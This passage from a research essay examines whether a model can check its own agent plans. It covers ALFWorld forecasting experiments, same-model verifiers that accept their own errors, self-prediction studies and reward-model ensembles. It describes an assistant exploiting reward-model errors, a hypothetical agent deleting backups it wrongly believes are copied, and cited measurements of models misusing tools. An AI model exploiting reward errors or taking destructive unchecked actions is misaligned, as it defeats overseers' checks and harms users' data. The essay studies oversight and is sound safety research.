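| True next observation | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| True observation with newly visible objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
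| True observation for another candidate | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
| True observation with success and failure swapped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |

The scorers used the notes, since true ones helped and misleading ones hurt. But the models' own forecasts made no measurable difference to any of the three scorers. Corrections and new mistakes could have cancelled out in the average, but there can't have been many large shifts, because the scores with and without the forecasts correlated at 0.94 to 0.97.

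Like mismatched notes, mismatched forecasts can cause harm in web tasks. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a WebDreamer-style summary describes the result of a different action from the one being evaluated. Such a forecast can read well and still lead the scorer to prefer a candidate for the wrong reason.

A predictor that can't look at the environment can't achieve all of the gain from true observations. The planning program uses the location of every object, so it counts a choice as wrong even if the agent lacked the information to choose better. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to visit or open a place the agent hadn't yet seen. True observations raised accuracy on these decisions by 18 to 21 points, largely by revealing what was inside.

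The row with hidden objects is therefore a fairer target for a predictor that has learned the rules but has no information about what is inside closed cabinets. That target is a gain of 7.2 points for Llama-8B and only about 2.5 for the larger models. Self-simulation achieved none of this gain, but the larger models had little to gain.

### One belief, used twice

In one decision, Llama-8B's task was to examine a CD under a desk lamp. It was standing at a garbage can and had just seen the CD on it. Without notes, it gave its highest score, 7.34, to taking the CD, which was correct. It then forecast that going to the garbage can, where it already stood, would bring it to the can and reveal the CD. With that forecast as a note, the score of this useless move rose from 6.82 to 7.47, making it the top choice. When the note instead gave the game's actual response, "Nothing happens," the score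 fell to 5.04.

Such forecasts were typical of Llama-8B, which described 86% of the impossible actions as if they had worked, compared with 25% for Qwen-27B and 27% for Gemma-31B. Forecasting feasibility correctly mattered most for the choice. When Llama-8B's forecasts were right about the feasibility of all four candidates, they raised its accuracy by 10.7 points. When forecasts were wrong about even one candidate's feasibility, they lowered accuracy for every model.

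Chen and Chen attribute the lack of an overall gain to using the same model for both the forecast and the score. If the model wrongly judges that an action will work, it scores the action too highly and then writes a forecast that supports the score. The forecast also adds little when the model correctly judges that an action will fail, because the score is already low.

The larger models fit the second case. They ranked the impossible action last in about 60% of decisions. They forecast the failure in 84% (Qwen-27B) and 80% (Gemma-31B) of those decisions, but in only 62% of the others, where a warning was more likely to help. Without notes, these models chose the impossible action in only 3.7% and 2.6% of decisions, so most warnings had no mistake to prevent.

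For a safety check, the share of impossible actions that the model still chooses is more relevant than overall accuracy. Ordinary self-simulation didn't lower this share. With forecasts, it was 3.9% for Qwen-27B, 2.8% for Gemma-31B and 20.8% for Llama-8B, up from 20.7%.

Asking the same model a more specific question worked better. Chen and Chen had each model first state whether the action's preconditions held, for example whether the agent was holding the object it wanted to move, and then write its forecast. In one version, the scorer saw only a sentence stating whether the action was forecast to succeed. The share of impossible choices fell to 1.3% for Qwen-27B, 0.5% for Gemma-31B and 15.2% for Llama-8B.

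The models therefore had some relevant knowledge that they didn't use when given an open-ended request for a forecast, so those errors were lapses. With the change, however, overall accuracy stayed about the same for Qwen-27B and fell by 2.3 points for Gemma-31B, and Llama-8B's precondition checks rejected a quarter of the actions that were possible. These drawbacks make the change a poor choice for an agent trying to finish quickly, but it might suit a check meant to block bad actions.

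Training a model to write forecasts doesn't necessarily improve them. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on examples that included predictions of what would follow. The model learned to write passages that looked like foresight, but they were often inaccurate. The researchers got better results by first training the model on a large set of agent records with summaries of what happened next.

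### Forecasts from another model

If self-simulation fails because it repeats the scorer's beliefs, forecasts from a model with better knowledge should help. Chen and Chen tested this by giving models each other's forecasts for the same candidates. Qwen-27B's forecasts raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points and cut its share of impossible choices from 20.7% to 12.5%. But they had little effect on Gemma-31B, whose accuracy fell by 1.0 point. Llama-8B's optimistic forecasts lowered Qwen-27B's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma-31B's by 2.5 points.

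These models come from three developers, so every exchange was between model families. The only gain came when Llama-8B used forecasts from a more capable model. Gemma-31B did not gain from Qwen-27B's forecasts, so a different family was not enough by itself. A stronger model from Llama's own family might have helped Llama-8B just as much, but the experiment didn't include one.

Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B made different mistakes. When the agent was told to go where it already stood, Gemma-31B forecast an arrival 98% of the time and Qwen-27B only 22%. This difference didn't lead to better choices, probably because Gemma-31B seldom chose impossible actions. The exchange is therefore weak evidence about planners with serious blind spots that another model family might not share.

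WebDreamer's results also depended on which model generated the forecasts. When the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B generated them instead of GPT-4o, success on VisualWebArena was 17.2%, no better than the reactive agent's 17.6%. The smaller model's forecasts did appear to help on Online-Mind2Web, where success was 31%, compared with 26% for the reactive agent.

### Better results over whole games

Self-simulation does much better when the model plays complete games. Chen and Chen ran the two larger models on 134 games of up to 40 steps each. At every step, the model sampled eight actions and kept up to four different ones. It then scored them with one of the notes below and carried out the best. The table gives the percentage of games each model completed.

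| Method | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent, no scoring | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Scoring without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Purpose of each action | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Earlier observations of the same place | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| The model's own forecasts | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| True next observations | 88.8 | 77.6 |
| Forecasts for other candidates | 76.1 | not run |

Qwen-27B completed 109 games when it scored actions alone and 121 when it scored them with its own forecasts, slightly more than with true observations. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 3.7 to 14.2 percentage points. Most of this gain doesn't require prediction, because notes with earlier observations accounted for 8 of the 12 extra games. For an action such as going to a shelf, these notes just repeat what the agent last saw there or state that it hasn't been there.

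In one game, Qwen-27B had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it visited twelve shelves in order, opened two cabinets and the safe, then went through the same twelve shelves again and never found the watch. With self-simulation, it forecast watches in several plausible places, searched some of them, and finished in 16 steps after finding a watch in a drawer where it had not forecast one. The dresser was the only forecast location that actually contained a watch, and the agent never went there. The forecasts were mostly wrong, but they steered the agent away from the shelves.

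Across all the games, Qwen-27B's forecasts reduced the share of moves that returned to an already visited place from 39% to 32%. The forecasts also contained some useful guesses about where objects were. When the agent followed a forecast that the object it needed was in a new place, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% of first visits without notes.

Chen and Chen's explanation is that a bare action such as "go to shelf 3" leaves the scorer to search a long history for anything relevant, while a forecast puts the relevant fact next to the action. If so, self-simulation corrects lapses, since the agent has already seen the shelf. However, the scorer's prompt included at most the last ten steps, so notes about earlier visits may also have restored facts that were no longer in the prompt.

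The evidence for self-simulation is weaker with Gemma-31B. Using its forecasts gained 6.0 points over scoring bare actions, but scoring bare actions had made the agent worse than the reactive agent. With self-simulation it reached 76.9%, about the same as the reactive agent. Each method also had only one sampling run, so the evidence that self-simulation improves on the reactive agent comes mainly from Qwen-27B.

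### How far the findings reach

ALFWorld is one text environment with fixed rules, and the study tested forecasts only one step ahead. The largest model had 31 billion parameters, and Qwen-27B ran with its reasoning mode off. Larger models might predict the consequences of their actions better, or infer something from a forecast that their first score didn't reflect. Websites are less predictable than a household game, so different kinds of error could matter there.

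Chen and Chen's study also does not show that WebDreamer's own gains came from repeating known facts. Their main prompt asked for the exact text the game would return, while WebDreamer's asks for a description of changes. When they asked for a description closer to WebDreamer's, Llama-8B gained 2.7 points and the larger models lost about 3 points. Settling the question would require testing the same placebo notes on WebDreamer's websites.

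Self-simulation was also unreliable in studies with other models and tasks, though their results differ on when it helps. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one model as both agent and predictor. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in ALFWorld, an existing method of simulating future steps lowered the success rate from 49.3% without forecasts to 38.8%. A version that stored real outcomes and withheld low-confidence forecasts reached 50.8%, but its small gain over no forecasts could be due to chance.

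In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same base model to propose and judge actions on 360 desktop software tasks. Forecasts helped when the model had no tutorial for the task. When it had a tutorial for both proposing and judging, Qwen3-VL-32B completed 57.4% of tasks without forecasts, 52 to 54% with its own text forecasts, and about 58% with screenshots of what would really happen. The real screenshots added almost nothing, mainly because the judge often failed to recognize from them whether the task was progressing or complete.

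*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) found a similar problem when agents could choose to consult an exact copy of their environment. Apart from OpenAI's GPT-5 models, most did worse on average with this option than without it. A correct forecast may therefore not prevent a mistake if the model reading it draws the wrong conclusion.

Tutorials can supply information about consequences that a model can't predict on its own. In *R-WoM* (2025), by Mei, Guo and colleagues, three models planned complete procedures for websites and desktop programs. When the models worked from memory, their plans matched the correct procedure in 50 to 65% of cases. When they could consult relevant tutorials, the figure was 85 to 95%. This works only if the documentation is accurate, and in the snapshot example it is not.

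### The snapshot plan

Suppose the storage agent considers deleting the old snapshots, moving them to cheaper storage, or listing the contents of the archive. It would be right to forecast that the deletion command will succeed, but it is mistaken about what will remain afterwards. A check of the command's preconditions could miss this mistake because nothing prevents the agent from deleting the snapshots.

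The forecast for listing the archive could do more damage. Because the agent believes the documentation, it would predict that the listing shows two years of copies, so looking would seem unnecessary. Actually running the listing would return nothing, which would stop the plan. In ALFWorld, true observations helped most when the best action was to look somewhere new, while the models' own forecasts changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +2.1 points.

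If the agent has already read the backup job's error log, forecasting the deletion might remind it of the log, just as Qwen-27B's forecasts reminded it of the shelves it had searched. A note that repeats everything the agent has read about the archive might do the same without any forecast. The developer could also ask the agent whether the archive holds the snapshots and what the evidence is. If the agent hasn't read the log, the only evidence it could cite is the outdated documentation page.

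## What a fresh check by the same model finds and misses

In self-simulation, the planner predicts the consequences of its action from the same history that led it to propose the action. A developer can give the same model a better chance of catching mistakes by starting a new context without the planner's earlier reasoning, asking a narrower question, or letting the model look things up. Sharing a model may also help, because the predictor should be able to interpret any plan the planner can write and may predict the planner's next actions better than a different model would.

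### A checker that can follow the plan

A weaker model may not understand a plan well enough to see what is wrong with it, and it then tends to approve the plan. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this with mathematical proofs. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models grade the same steps, including these five:

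| Verifier | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 98% |

The ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve such problems. Newer models have overtaken all of these, but the gap between writer and checker is what matters here. If a developer's only outside model were as far behind the planner as Llama-3.3-70B was behind GPT-5, it might miss about 90% of the planner's errors. Even the same-model check in the earlier example, which missed 77% of harmful plans because of blind spots, would do better.

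The three models that wrote the solutions also graded their own. On most problems, a model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly, which Pandit and colleagues take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But this is a low bar. A model that passes every step grades the same share correctly as it solved correctly, so to do better it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

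Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, and better on its own. Gemini's errors may therefore be harder for any model to detect, rather than especially hard for Gemini.

### Forecasting the planner's next moves

Some of a plan's consequences depend on the planner's later actions. If the storage agent deletes the snapshots and a restore then fails, the agent might stop and report the problem, or overwrite something else while trying to fix it. The same model could predict that choice better than a different model would, because it has the same weights as the planner.

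In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They fine-tuned a model to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be, and fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while the more capable GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

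The models' advantage in predicting themselves has limits that matter for plans. Before the fine-tuning, they predicted themselves about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Even after it, they couldn't beat that rule on properties of long outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. An agent's later actions are usually long and depend on how its environment responds, so predicting them is more like the tasks where the models failed than the ones where they succeeded.

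Later studies dispute where the advantage comes from. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song (2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction and found no evidence that a model's answers reveal more about its own word probabilities than a nearly identical model's answers do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar argument, that a model is better at predicting models that resemble it, and it resembles itself most. If so, a sibling built on the same base model could predict the planner almost as well as the planner predicts itself.

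*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives some support to the other side. It found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour more than explanations from different model families did, even when those came from stronger models. But the comparison doesn't show whether this advantage comes from the model's knowledge of itself or from knowledge that a closely related model would also have.

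The study closest to plan checks found almost no advantage in having a model predict its own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often nine models, under different conditions, did things such as misusing tools or giving in to pushback. They also showed each model the test items and asked it to predict its own rates. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the real rates. When the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. Averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35.

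When models had only a description of the situation, they also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. A developer forecasting the planner's next moves would therefore do better to ask about a capable agent in general, or to supply a record of what the planner did in similar cases. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, a separate model that read such a record predicted the behaviour better than the model the record described (0.28 against 0.19). In tests with longer tasks, though, the models saw only the opening state, so low scores may partly reflect how hard it is to forecast a long interaction.

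### A narrower question and more evidence

The better argument for a shared model is that a second look can differ from the first even when both use the same weights. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists four sources of advantage. Several attempts at a task reveal alternatives missing from a single attempt. A checker can also concentrate on particular claims in the finished product, look up evidence that the original attempt didn't use, and follow instructions based on past failures.

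Their system uses all four. The model attempts a task ten times. In one new context, it finds claims on which the attempts differ and checks them against the source files. In another, it looks for errors in claims that all ten share. In a third, it weighs the findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it. Across five benchmarks of office and coding work, this raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score by 6.2 points over a single attempt, and Claude Opus 4.8's by 6.4. A simpler checker, with the same files and tools but no special instructions, raised each model's average by about 3.5 points.

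Errors that all ten attempts shared were much harder to correct. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, 34% of the claims on which Opus's ten attempts agreed were wrong. When the checker could only choose among the attempts, it gained 6.1 points on tasks where they disagreed and 0.6 points where they gave the same answer. This is partly unavoidable, because choosing among ten copies of a mistake can't remove it. But the context that searched for shared errors also missed many of them. In about 70% of the cases where it accepted a shared error, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

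The checker therefore needed to be told which mistakes to look for. Zhang and colleagues gave it written lists of common ones, such as a growth rate that doesn't cover the years in its label. Removing the lists lowered the score by 2.1 points with Flash and 2.3 with Opus. They also showed Opus graded failures on practice tasks and had it revise the lists. In separate runs on two benchmarks, the revised lists included a warning not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the ten attempts.

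Comparing ten storage plans based on the same outdated page probably wouldn't reveal the mistake. Instructing the checker to inspect any backup that a deletion relies on could reveal it, even if the checker is the planner's own model. VeriHarness shows that such a check can be useful, but not that it is better than a check by another model, because every verifier in the study used the generator's model.

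### How readily models accept their own errors

*Verification Mirage*, by Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), tests same-model checks more directly. It uses six small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and five sets of medical questions. Each model answered the questions, then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a new context and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. This rate is the closest counterpart to a conditional miss rate with the same model as planner and predictor.

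A high rate could just mean that the models accept almost anything. To find out whether they were especially likely to accept their own errors, Jin and colleagues had all six judge the wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written each answer. This produced 122,364 judgements. Comparing acceptance rates directly would still mislead if some models were more lenient, or if some models' errors were more plausible to everyone, as Gemini's may have been in Hard2Verify. The statistical analysis therefore gives each of these effects its own term:

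log odds(accept) = a_v + b_g + c_d + s_v × [g = v] + u

v is the verifier, g is the model that wrote the answer, and d is the dataset. a_v is high for a lenient verifier, and b_g is high for a model whose errors verifiers accept easily. The bracket equals 1 when a verifier judges its own answer and 0 otherwise, so s_v measures how much more readily the verifier accepts its own errors. The last term, u, covers random differences between questions, between inputs, and in how each verifier handles each question.

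For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the verifier had written it. The effect on the acceptance rate depends on the starting rate. If a verifier accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means it accepts 93%.

Jin and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers to test whether models prefer their own answers regardless of correctness. Most of the models also accepted their own correct answers more readily, but on average the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, with a 95% interval from 2 to 12. The difference varied a lot between models and was reversed for two of them, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. Some preference for their own correct answers is expected, because a model that checks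 an answer by solving the problem again will tend to agree with itself whether it is right or wrong.

Answering the question again rarely corrected the error. Without seeing their first answer, the models gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new attempts were correct. Most of these errors therefore behaved like blind spots, although a different question might have brought out knowledge the models weren't using.

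Showing the proposed answer also made the models more likely to agree with it. In one test, Phi-4-Multimodal judged 68 pairs of answers, each pair a "yes" and a "no" to the same question about the same image. It accepted both answers in 63 of the pairs.

### A repair with the same model

Jin and colleagues then changed what the model had to do, without training it or adding another model. Their method, MirageCheck, rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted. It has three stages:

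1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. It then compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question about a visible feature that would tell them apart.
2. **Measure.** In a new context, the model sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It records what it observes.
3. **Bind.** The model receives the observation and both answers in random order, without knowing which one came first. It chooses the answer that the observation supports, and the original answer stands only if the model chooses it.

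The repair cut false acceptance from 71.0% to 44.8%, averaged over the per-model results. The best of the other methods tested reached about 59%. The same results imply that the repair also raised the share of correct answers the check rejected, from about 19% to 36%. The repaired check still isn't a good one. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, rose only from 55.2% to 59.8%, and random guessing would score 50%.

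Rejecting more answers explains only part of MirageCheck's gain. On one dataset, ordinary checking accepted 72.5% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 40.3%. Rejecting the same number of answers at random reduced the rate only to 66.3%, and rejecting an answer whenever one fresh solution disagreed with it reduced the rate to 64.9%. The fresh solution is more useful for deciding what to observe than for voting on the answer.

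A further experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests why. They asked five of the models to judge statements about whether a marked region lay left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. The models were right 48% of the time with no extra information, 44% when told the region's position on the wrong axis (such as its height when the statement was about left and right), and 57% when told its position on the relevant axis. The extra information helped only when it could settle the question, and even then the models often failed to use it.

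When a model judges something a second time, it uses the same knowledge as before, so it tends to reach the same conclusion. An observation can contradict that conclusion, as long as the expected answer doesn't influence what the model observes. When the model could see the two competing answers during the Measure stage, false acceptance rose by 3 percentage points.

For the snapshot plan, the neutral question might be "What is the date of the newest file in the archive?" But MirageCheck needs a rival answer to arrive at that question, and a fresh planner that reads the same documentation would probably propose the same deletion. A fixed rule to inspect the backup before any deletion would avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on the model doubting the documentation.

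### From judging answers to forecasting effects

The size of the effect in Verification Mirage probably won't carry over to plan checks. The models it tested had at most about 8 billion parameters, and in a smaller comparison their false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher for answers about medical images than for answers about general ones. The strongest verifiers in Hard2Verify caught most of the wrong steps, including many of their own. Forecasting also differs from approving an answer, because a predictor that has to describe what a deletion will do, without being shown what the planner expects, has no stated answer to agree with.

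Hiding the answer from the checker may reduce its tendency to agree, but it doesn't remove a mistaken belief that the planner and checker share. Most of the errors about medical images remained when the answer was hidden. In ALFWorld, the models' own forecasts didn't reduce the share of impossible actions they chose. Because these tasks are very different, the results make it more plausible that the problem extends to forecasts of real plans.

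Average forecasting accuracy doesn't show how serious the problem is. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) examined forecasts a model made in its reasoning while working at a command line. The forecasts were right 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after the model was trained to predict how environments respond. But these figures cover good and bad actions together, so they don't show how often the model was wrong about the bad ones.

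Checking a plan also differs from checking the medical image in what the checker can observe. The image was available throughout, so a better question could direct the model to evidence it already had. A plan's effects don't exist yet when the predictor makes its forecast, so a check can test only the present facts on which the forecast depends, such as what the archive contains or which systems use a storage volume. The checker needs access to those facts.

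## Shared pretraining and the selection of plans

A planner usually considers several plans and proposes the one that looks best to it. A plan can look best because it is good or because the planner is wrong about it. Suppose the storage agent compares five ways to cut the bill. Compressing logs, moving files to cheaper storage and two similar options would each save a little. Deleting the old snapshots would save far more and seems to lose no data, because the agent wrongly believes the archive has copies. Without that belief, it would have ranked deletion last. The agent therefore chooses deletion because of its mistake, and a predictor that makes the same mistake will confirm the choice.

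*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem for decision analysts, who rank alternatives by estimated value. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest one is too high on average. If three plans are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

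### The best of 100 plans

How much of this error a predictor repeats depends on how much of it the two models share. For any plan, write the planner's estimate as P and the predictor's as Q:

P = V + S + E₁

Q = V + S + E₂

V is the plan's true value, S is an error that both models make, and E₁ and E₂ are errors that each makes on its own. S includes blind spots from a common base model and errors caused by a false documentation page that both models read. E₁ and E₂ include most lapses and the randomness of any single answer.

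Suppose all the terms are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and V has a variance of 1. Let S have a variance of 0.8, and E₁ and E₂ a variance of 0.2 each. The planner's estimates then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning estimate averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. With normal terms, each part of the estimate contributes to this total in proportion to its variance:

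E[S | plan chosen] = Var(S) / (Var(V) + Var(S) + Var(E₁)) × 3.55 = 0.4 × 3.55 = 1.42

The chosen plan's true value averages 1.77, and the planner's own error, E₁, adds the remaining 0.35. The predictor repeats the shared error S but not E₁, so its forecast averages 3.19, which is 1.42 above the plan's true value.

If S instead has variance 0.2 and each model's own error has variance 0.8, the planner is as accurate as before and chooses equally good plans. But the shared error of the chosen plan averages only 0.35, and the predictor's forecast averages 2.13. The two predictors differ in average error only on plans the planner has chosen, because on a plan picked at random neither would be too high or too low on average.

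| Plans to choose from | True value of the chosen plan | Shared error, if its variance is 0.8 | Shared error, if its variance is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.42 | 0.35 |

A wider search finds better plans, but also plans that both models overrate more. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for the planner's overestimate. If the estimates' errors have variance v, and a share λ of the estimates' total variance comes from true value, the highest-rated of N plans is overestimated on average by √(v(1 − λ)) × m_N, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Here v is 1 and λ is one half, which gives 1.77, the sum of the 1.42 and the 0.35. The formula covers the evaluator's whole error, including the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next.

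The same model can be used to estimate how much less accurate an independent predictor could be and still match one that shares the planner's errors. For the predictor with the large shared error, squared error averages 1 on a random plan and about 2.75 on the plan chosen from 100. A predictor whose errors are unrelated to the planner's is equally accurate on both, so its error variance could be as high as about 2.75 before it did worse on the chosen plan. If the planner compares only four candidates, as many web agents do at each step, this limit falls to about 1.2. A moderately more capable model related to the planner could then be a better predictor than an unrelated one.

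### From overestimates to missed harms

In these examples the chosen plan is still good on average, and the only fault is an inflated forecast. Harmful plans that look good matter more for a safety check. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that propose and test changes to themselves, works out a simple case of this. A change has a true effect of −1, and the estimate of its effect has a random error with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the system accepts the change only when the estimate is above zero, the error in the accepted cases averages 1.53.

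In this example, a planner that proposes a harmful plan only when its own estimate is positive overestimates the harmful plans it proposes by an average of 1.53. If the predictor shares 80% of the error variance, it repeats 1.22 of that error, and its forecast averages +0.22. If it shares 20%, it repeats 0.31, and its forecast averages −0.69. A predictor that passes any plan with a forecast above zero would pass 16% of such harmful plans if they came from another source. Of the harmful plans this planner proposes, it passes 62% when 80% of the error variance is shared and 24% when 20% is shared.

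Selecting among many candidates raises these conditional miss rates further. Suppose, as a worst case, that all 100 candidates are harmful, each with a true value of −1, and the planner proposes the one with the highest estimate. The predictor passes about 93% of the proposals if it shares 80% of its error variance with the planner, and about 31% if it shares 20%. A planner could come close to this situation when a task has no safe solution and the planner keeps searching until something looks acceptable.

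Real errors are unlikely to be normally distributed. One false belief can leave most estimates unchanged but make a few plans look far better than they are, and the planner will tend to pick those plans. A model that assumes normal errors would then understate the problem.

### A second estimator that is too similar

The same difficulty arises in Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method in which a program learns to estimate the value of each available action. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that the standard method uses the same estimates to select the best action and to evaluate it, which makes the values too high. Double Q-learning keeps two independent estimators and has one evaluate the action that the other selects. Double DQN, a later version for neural networks, uses an older copy of the same network as its second estimator and removes only part of the bias. A predictor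 fine-tuned from the planner's base model may have a similar weakness.

Fresh data does not necessarily help either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example of a treatment with a variable dose. The analyst fits a straight line to a relationship that isn't straight. The line predicts a large benefit at the highest dose, where there is little data, so the analyst picks that dose, but its real benefit is zero. Using separate data to choose the dose and to evaluate it does not prevent this, because the error comes from assuming a straight line.

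*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and several methods each picked one. Having a model score its own candidates worked hardly any better than taking the most common answer, and it worked worse on one set of olympiad problems. Choosing by agreement among different models worked better, but the errors they shared limited the gain. This compares a single judge with a group, though, so some of the improvement may come from having more judges.

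### The pretraining-seed experiment

The closest controlled test of shared pretraining is *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, December 2023), which studied reward models. These models score a text by how much people would prefer it. Developers use them to choose among a language model's answers or to train that model, and both uses favour answers that the reward model overrates. Gleave and Irving had reported in 2022 that combining several reward models didn't help, and suspected that the models were too similar because they shared one pretrained model.

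To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and determined which sample of a common web corpus the model saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model for each of three tasks, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were scoring summaries of Reddit posts, scoring an assistant's replies, and judging whether a summary of a news article was consistent with the article.

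All 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they picked the summary that people preferred 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The experiment therefore separates the effect of independence from the effect of capability, which most comparisons of language models do not do.

For each Reddit post, a separate model wrote up to 64 summaries, one reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the other reward models scored that summary. The table gives the average scores at the largest size.

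| Summaries to choose from | Selector's own score | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

With only one summary to choose from, the three averages are the same. They diverge as the number of summaries grows, as the selection argument predicts. When the selector chose from 64 summaries, it overrated the one it scored highest by 0.53 compared with the models that had different pretraining. The models that shared its pretraining overrated the same summary by 0.28, about half as much.

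At the two smaller sizes they repeated more than 70%. For the assistant's replies, with 32 to choose from, the repeated share was 64% at the smallest size, 52% at the middle size and 41% at the largest. The overlap may shrink as models grow, but three sizes are too few to extrapolate to current models. At every size, models that shared the selector's pretraining still rated its choices higher than the other models did.

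The reward models also often disagreed about which of 64 summaries was best. Two of the largest models chose the same summary 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't. By chance, they would agree less than 2% of the time.

### Combining models with different seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models and selected the summary with the highest average score. They measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one the writing model produced without selection. With 64 candidate summaries and the largest reward models, the win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for five that shared their pretraining, and 90.0% for five with different pretraining.

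The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, since it hadn't seen that data. For summaries, the ensemble whose members had different pretraining was again clearly better. For the assistant's replies, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly when they chose among 32 replies, though both beat a single model.

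The advantage of different pretraining could be much larger when the reward models trained the assistant than when they only chose among its replies. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour during this training, and lowering it lets the assistant exploit the reward models' errors more. Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 with the smallest reward models. The larger model's score for the assistant then fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with five that shared their pretraining, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with five that had different pretraining.

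Some errors were common to every seed. After training with ensembles of differently pretrained reward models, the assistant used lists in about half its replies, compared with 8% of the replies in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. Summaries of news articles, which were rewarded for consistency with the article, became shorter and left out numbers, so they had less content that could contradict it. The individual reward models rewarded the same habits, so averaging their scores couldn't expose the mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the training had pushed the outputs far from the preference data, into a range where all the models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

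The experiment is relevant to a planner and predictor because it shows that two equally accurate models can differ in how well they check a selected output, and that a different pretraining run is enough to cause the difference. All the models used the same corpus, architecture and preference data, so the experiment can't show how much a different developer's model would add. The models were also small by current standards, and they scored short texts rather than forecasting what an action would do. The score from models with different pretraining is not the true value either, so the estimate that models sharing the selector's pretraining run repeat about half of its overrating leaves out any error common to all five runs.

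### Later evidence on what reward models inherit

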